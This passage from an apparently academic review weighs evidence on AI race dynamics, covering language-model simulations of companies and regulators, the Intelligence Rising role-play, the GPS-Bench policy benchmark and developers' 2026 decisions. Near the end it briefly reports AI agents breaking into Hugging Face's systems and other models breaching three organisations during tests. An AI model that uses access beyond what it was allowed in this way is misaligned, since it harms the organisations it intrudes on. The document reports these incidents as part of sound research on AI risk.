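| Number of players | Unsafe moves by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Unsafe development did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although it does in several of the mathematical models. This is weak evidence against those models, because adding companies also meant that more of them had to share the same market. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs, the number of rivals and the length of the prompt all changed together, and they draw no conclusion about group size alone.

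The larger races also show why it is hard to tell whether falling behind makes players reckless. With no sentence about the executive's attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20 per cent of its decisions when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when last. With a bold executive the pattern reversed, to 63 per cent when leading or tied and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues point out that unsafe moves are also how players take the lead, so the leaders include many who were already inclined to be unsafe. The human experiment has the same problem, because its players' positions also resulted from their earlier choices.

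### Simulations of AI governance

Other generative simulations include regulators, investors or customers. In Balabanova and colleagues' media game, language models play a developer, a regulator, a user and a commentator. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market around AI benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) ask whether insurance against AI failures would lead more companies to use AI. The three simulations are based on different amounts of data.

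| Simulation | Drawn from data | Set by the researchers | Players compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balabanova and colleagues | Nothing on the effects of actual regulation | All payoffs | GPT-4o and Mistral Large |
| Dave and colleagues | How private test scores differ from public ones; what different professions use AI for | Which skills each benchmark measures; how much users value each skill | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and rule-based planners |
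| Yuan and colleagues | Failures by an AI agent in 68,058 simulated office tasks | What each failure costs; how ready a firm must be to adopt AI | Qwen3-8B and a rule-based version |

In Balabanova and colleagues' runs, each language model makes one choice without communicating with the others. The models don't receive the results or choose again, so the runs don't show how governance would develop over time. The evolutionary half of the study shows this by letting successful strategies spread.

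A developer in this game has to guess what the other players will do. If commentators investigate developers and users follow their advice, an unsafe developer sells nothing, while a safe one earns its sales revenue minus the cost of safety. If commentators don't investigate and are wrong half the time, safe and unsafe developers sell equally often, so without an effective regulator, safety only adds a cost. A language model that chose as game theory predicts would show that it had reasoned well about these payoffs, but not that real developers face them, because the game-theoretic analysis and the language model tests both assume the same payoffs.

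Dave and colleagues' simulation is more ambitious, with six AI companies and 51 groups of users over 40 monthly rounds. Language models make the spending and intervention decisions for the companies, the regulator and the investors, while fixed rules control the users and the media. The researchers ask whether keeping test questions secret brings benchmark scores closer to how well AI systems serve their users. When they made every benchmark private, the gap between scores and user satisfaction shrank on ten of 13 benchmarks and widened on three.

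A private test may weight skills differently from a public one. Suppose an AI system rates 0.8 on reasoning and 0.5 on medical knowledge. It would score 0.59 on a public medical test where knowledge counts for 70 per cent of the score and reasoning for 30 per cent. If the private version weights the two skills equally, the system would score 0.65, although it is no more useful to doctors.

This result hardly depends on the language models. Rule-based planners produced a change in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks, and in those runs more than nine-tenths of the change came directly from the scoring formula. The finding is easier to trust because anyone can check the formula. The choice of planner did matter in a small comparison on conflicts of interest among evaluators, where market concentration moved in opposite directions with rule-based planners and language models.

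Dave and colleagues caution that they chose the skill weights behind every score themselves, that a different set of benchmarks changes which gaps widen, and that the simulation does not predict the behavior of any real market.

Yuan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from less varied evidence. They simulated 300 firms for 300 days, three times with insurance and three times without. At the end, 84 per cent of firms were using AI in the runs with insurance, compared with 75 per cent in the runs without it. Four firms went bankrupt across the three insured runs, compared with 13 across the three uninsured runs. They conclude that insurance can work as "AI risk infrastructure" and support more stable adoption.

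Part of that effect is written into the program. A firm adopts AI only if the language model gives a readiness score above a threshold, and the threshold falls when more of the firm's neighbours use AI. Without an insurance market, the formula reduces the share of neighbours using AI by 20 per cent, so a share of 50 per cent counts as 40 per cent. With an insurance market, the reduction shrinks as more neighbours take out policies. If 40 per cent are insured and there have been no recent claims, the same share counts as about 44 per cent. The presence of an insurance market also lowers the threshold directly, by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

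These adjustments are small, and insurance also helps firms in the simulation by paying for their losses. But Yuan and colleagues don't list the adjustments among the settings for their sensitivity analysis, so it is unclear how much of the extra adoption the adjustments cause. Running the insured market without them would show this. The simulation also favours insurance by leaving out any tendency for insured firms to become less careful.

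Several of the tests that Yuan and colleagues present as validation are verification, because they confirm that the program works as intended but provide no evidence about real firms. One test confirms that the simulated firms see only three of the four AI vendors when they choose, but the program never shows them more than three. Another finds that the firms prefer cheaper insurance, but a fixed formula that penalises high premiums, rather than the language model, chooses the policy.

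### Exploration and policy advice

Dave et al. and Liu et al. see generative simulations as a way to find hypotheses, which researchers should then test against people or real data. Balabanova et al. argue for using models in policy sooner, because AI is developing so quickly that the situation may have changed by the time there is good data on different kinds of regulation. This is a good reason to start modelling early, but it doesn't make language models more accurate as simulations of regulators or companies.

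Pham and colleagues' results show how much policy advice could depend on which language model is used as the player. When the maximum risk of losing everything through unsafe development rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of unsafe moves falls by 46 percentage points with Gemini 3 Flash but rises by 2 points with GPT-5-nano. A government considering a policy that raises this risk for companies would conclude from the first simulation that it works and from the second that it doesn't. Testing more language models would reveal the disagreement, but choosing between them requires evidence of how companies respond. Even if all the models gave similar results, they might share a tendency that companies don't have.

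Exploration can still help a policy maker when someone can check the discovery without relying on the language model. If a language model found a loophole in a proposed regulation, like the single unsafe move that beats an always-safe rival in the two-player race, officials could confirm it from the text of the rules and close it without knowing whether any real company behaves like the model.

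## Comparison with expert role-play and recorded events

Expert role-play and records of what companies and governments have done can also provide evidence about how they behave in a race. Role-play draws on the knowledge of people familiar with these organisations, but its results also depend on whoever designs the game and decides what each move achieves.

### How Intelligence Rising works

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, teams of players act as governments and technology companies that compete to develop advanced AI. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began with a free-form version in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports more than 30 sessions with 3 to 70 participants. In the free-form version, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and a game lasted four to eight turns, each covering one or two years.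 The facilitator decided what every action achieved, sometimes using a random number.

A design workshop in 2019 produced a more structured game with four teams, two for states and two for companies. The eight roles in its first version were the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. A game usually takes four to five hours, according to the March 2025 Axios news report *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

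In each turn, the teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices. A team may take two policy actions of any kind, such as taxing a company or spying on a rival. It also assigns its AI researchers, or "talent", to open or secret projects on a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries must come before others. In the 2019 design, players roll one die per unit of talent to see whether a project succeeds. The facilitator then works out the results of all the moves together and adjusts each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

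*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Its data are the reflections of the game's three senior facilitators, whom a specialist guided through a structured set of questions.

The facilitators reported that companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Teams repeatedly made international agreements, which then came under strain. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

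### Moves that race models leave out

Teams in Han and colleagues' race model can only develop safely or unsafely. The model therefore cannot represent a company that breaks a promise to a government to be careful, or a state that attacks the leading developer. Adding such moves can change the model's conclusions.

In Han and colleagues' short race, with unsafe development 1.5 times as fast as safe development, copying leads to safety once the setback risk exceeds 0.78. Suppose the risk is 0.6, and a hostile state also has a 50 per cent chance of destroying any unsafe project. An unsafe team then keeps its earnings with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is equivalent to a setback risk of 0.8, so copying now leads to safety. But if the state attacks safe projects just as often, it halves the value of every prize. This doesn't change how the strategies compare, so copying still leads to unsafe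 development.

A modeller who wants to add sabotage needs to know whether states attack reckless developers or whichever developer is leading. In the role-play games, the target was whoever was about to deploy transformative AI, which could include a careful developer. Role-play is good at raising questions like this but is much less reliable as evidence of how often real governments would attack.

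### What the designers put into the game

Avin and colleagues wanted to explore competition, so they added rules that make the teams compete for scarce talent. A race between these teams is therefore weak evidence that a race would develop without such rules. Axios nonetheless reported that the project "validates" growing alarm about runaway competition.

The designers' choice of winning numbers also affects how much a lead in talent helps. Suppose a company rolls one die per unit of talent, and its project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. A company with four units then succeeds 52 per cent of the time, and a company with two succeeds 31 per cent of the time. If a five also counts, these rates rise to 80 and 56 per cent, and the larger company's advantage shrinks from 1.7 times to 1.4 times. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's race model, a similar setting determines whether public information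 about capabilities makes a race more dangerous.

One purpose of the game is to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which helped to create the game. A facilitator with that aim might favour a dramatic crisis over an uneventful game, even unintentionally. The same few people ran the 43 games and later described what happened in them, so the games are not 43 independent observations.

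The players are not always experts on the people they play. Avin and colleagues found that many had some idea of what a US president cares about, but not of what technology executives or heads of AI laboratories care about. A race model has to get the behaviour of these executives and laboratory heads right.

Some evidence suggests that role-play can predict real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which both experts and novices forecast the outcomes of conflicts badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted did much better. This supports role-play over unaided judgement, but nobody can yet check a game set in the 2030s against real decisions, as the researchers could with those conflicts.

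Intelligence Rising could still provide a proper test of a race model if its organisers ran it as an experiment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a type of policy game in which organisers change the conditions and compare players' decisions. The organisers of Intelligence Rising could randomly assign half the games a smaller prize for finishing first, and have separate adjudicators rule on the moves without knowing the hypothesis. If the smaller prize cut the share of games that end in an unsafe deployment from 80 to 40 per cent, they would need about 23 games of each kind to detect the change four times out of five. The total is slightly more than the number of games in the published series.

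### Scoring a simulator against dated records

Many AI laws and policies already have known outcomes, so researchers can compare simulations of them with what happened. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 simulations with language-model agents, 15 of which had no support beyond looking plausible. The paper's benchmark instead tests predictions about policies against public records.

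The collection holds 1,233 laws, regulations and other policies. For each one, the system assembles the events that led up to it and a dated file on each actor. A legislator's file contains votes and sponsored bills, while a company's contains financial filings and lobbying disclosures. For the US export controls of 7 October 2022, which barred sales of advanced AI chips to China, a chipmaker's file should include only what was on record before that day. Such a file gives a language model much more information than an instruction to act like a typical chipmaker.

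The simulator then predicts whether the measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. It also predicts what each actor will do, from a list of 15 actions such as complying, lobbying or going to court. Human annotators have labelled 679 cases from cited evidence, and the main tests use cases from 2024 onwards. The paper's main text describes the actions as unscored, but its appendix includes scores for them.

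Le and colleagues score predictions of whether a measure will pass using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of adopted measures and the share of failed measures that the simulator predicts correctly. They found 558 AI-related bills in recent sessions of the US Congress, of which 14 became law. A program that always predicted failure would be right about 97 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. The other scores are versions of F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a simulator misses real cases or reports false ones.

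| Prediction | Simple baseline | One request covering all actors | One request per actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the measure passes | 0.86 (jurisdiction only) | 0.80, or 0.89 with earlier events | – |
| Which actors it affects | about 0.25 (name all 34) | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Whether it helps or harms them | 0.39 (always the commoner answer) | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| What they do | 0.12 (always "comply") | – | 0.25 |

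The first three rows show results for GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and the last row shows the best result, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The 0.25 baseline for affected actors is a rough calculation that assumes a measure affects about five of the 34 actors.

The scores for predicting whether a measure passes are less impressive than they look, because a prediction based only on where the measure comes from scores 0.86. Most bills in the US Congress fail, so a program can score well without understanding AI politics. Predictions of who gains and who loses are clearly better than the baseline, but the language model is given a list of the affected actors, so the score of 0.77 doesn't measure its ability to work out the whole chain from policy to consequences.

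The results are weakest for actions, which matter most in a race simulation. In 1,265 of the 2,466 test cases, the actor took no public action. Given a list of the actor's past actions, Qwen2.5-72B recognised only about 1 per cent of these cases. Actors in a simulated industry built this way would act far too often. In another test, one language model predicted an actor's response, and a second inferred from that response whether the policy had helped or harmed the actor. The inference was correct 62 per cent of the time, no better than always giving the more common answer.

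Letting the simulated actors exchange messages for three rounds raised the score for gains and losses from 0.65 to 0.70, still below the score for a single request covering all the actors. Detailed descriptions of the actors' interests helped two language models but made a third much worse. Examples of how actors had fared under earlier measures made the results more reliable. These results suggest that race modellers should collect records of each company's past actions before they write a personality for it.

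A match with the record can also be misleading. A simulation of a US programme to give researchers access to computing power identified the right participants but not how they came to take part. The actors representing NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed working with the other, and both companies did commit resources, worth $30 million and $20 million respectively. But Le and colleagues note that six firms had made parallel commitments to the government programme and the record shows no bilateral deal.

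### When the language model already knows the outcome

A language model may appear to predict an event described in its training data. Le and colleagues therefore chose GPT-3.5, whose training data supposedly end in September 2021, as their main predictor. They also removed words such as "enacted" from the descriptions and left out background events that happened after a measure was proposed.

To check these precautions, they asked language models directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later. GPT-3.5 answered four correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all six. Either GPT-3.5's training data run later than stated, or some answers were easy to guess. A small Qwen model answered only one correctly but still reproduced most of the later events in another test, so a low score on these questions doesn't show that a model has no information about later events.

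The descriptions are also a problem because, according to the appendix, the summaries give away the outcome for most US bills. When Le and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the titles of 329 US bills, its balanced accuracy was 0.55, barely better than chance. The main test, where it was 0.80, used different bills, so the leak may not account for the whole drop. Still, there is little evidence that the model can predict which US bills will pass without being given hints about the outcome.

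Predicting events that have not happened yet avoids the problem. Le and colleagues have stored 68 dated predictions to score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, because a bill's failure is certain only then. If AI bills keep passing at a rate of 14 in 558, fewer than two of the 68 will become law, which is too few to test whether the simulator can identify successful bills.

GPS-Bench also can't test a race model's central claim, that companies cut safety tests short to save time, because public records rarely show this. The records do show companies lobbying, suing and investing, so the benchmark could test a model's account of how companies respond to regulation in public.

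### What recorded behaviour in 2026 can test

Researchers can compare hundreds of AI policies, but they can observe only one race between today's leading developers. Some of those developers' decisions in 2026 look like evidence about that race. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares the company's latest models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

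On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he called for coordination on the pace of AI progress. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

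To compare these decisions with a two-action race model, someone has to code each one as safe or unsafe.

| Decision | Reason to code it as safe | Reason to code it as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The company gave up training time | It stopped only after its agents had attacked another company, and released a new model soon afterwards |
| Anthropic's pause | The company suspended higher-risk training | Its models had already breached three organisations, and the pause covered only part of its training |
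| Support for pacing | Outside evaluators could delay or prevent a dangerous release | A promise costs nothing until a company keeps it, and Anthropic soon released another model |

The answer also depends on how long a round lasts. If it lasts two weeks, OpenAI might count as safe for one round in August and unsafe for the next. If it lasts as long as it takes to develop a model, the pause and the release are parts of a single move. None of the three strategies in Han and colleagues' model reacts to a team's own setback, so the model cannot represent a company that stops because something has gone wrong.

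Even if independent coders agreed that both pauses were safe moves, this would not confirm a race model, because most race models can account for either choice. Han and colleagues' short race and Fudenberg and Koh's game both predict caution at high risk and racing at low risk. Since the real risk is unknown, a modeller could explain a pause by assuming high risk, or no pause by assuming low risk.

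Competition may not be needed to explain the pauses. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training again in late September after more incidents with its agents. A rule to stop after an accident would explain this without any reaction to rivals. Anthropic's announcement, 13 days after OpenAI's first, could have been a response to OpenAI or to Anthropic's own accidents. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a company that saw its rivals pause but had no accident, or one that had an accident while its rivals carried on.

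More cases would help only if they were reasonably independent. Suppose one model gives a 60 per cent chance that a company will pause after a serious accident, and another gives 30 per cent. One pause doubles the odds in favour of the first model, and five independent pauses would multiply them by 32. OpenAI and Anthropic knew about each other's accidents and faced the same public pressure, so their two pauses are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

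### A prediction that records could refute

Researchers could test Fernández Domingos and Han's claim that falling behind leads to unsafe development using companies' model releases. For each release, they would measure how many days outside evaluators had the model beforehand and how far its developer was behind the leader on a capability index chosen in advance. They would then pair each company's consecutive releases, using each release only once. If the claim holds for companies, the release with less testing time in each pair should usually be the one made when the company was further behind.

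Suppose the researchers collect 12 pairs and publish their criteria beforehand. Ten or more correct predictions would support the claim, because that would happen only about 2 per cent of the time if testing time had nothing to do with a company's position. Six or fewer would count heavily against it, because that would happen only about 2 per cent of the time if falling behind shortened testing in four out of five pairs. Seven to nine would leave the question open.

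This would still be an observational study. A company might test a minor update for less time regardless of its position, so the researchers should also decide in advance which releases to include. Companies do not always publish the dates the study would need, but the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in could record them.
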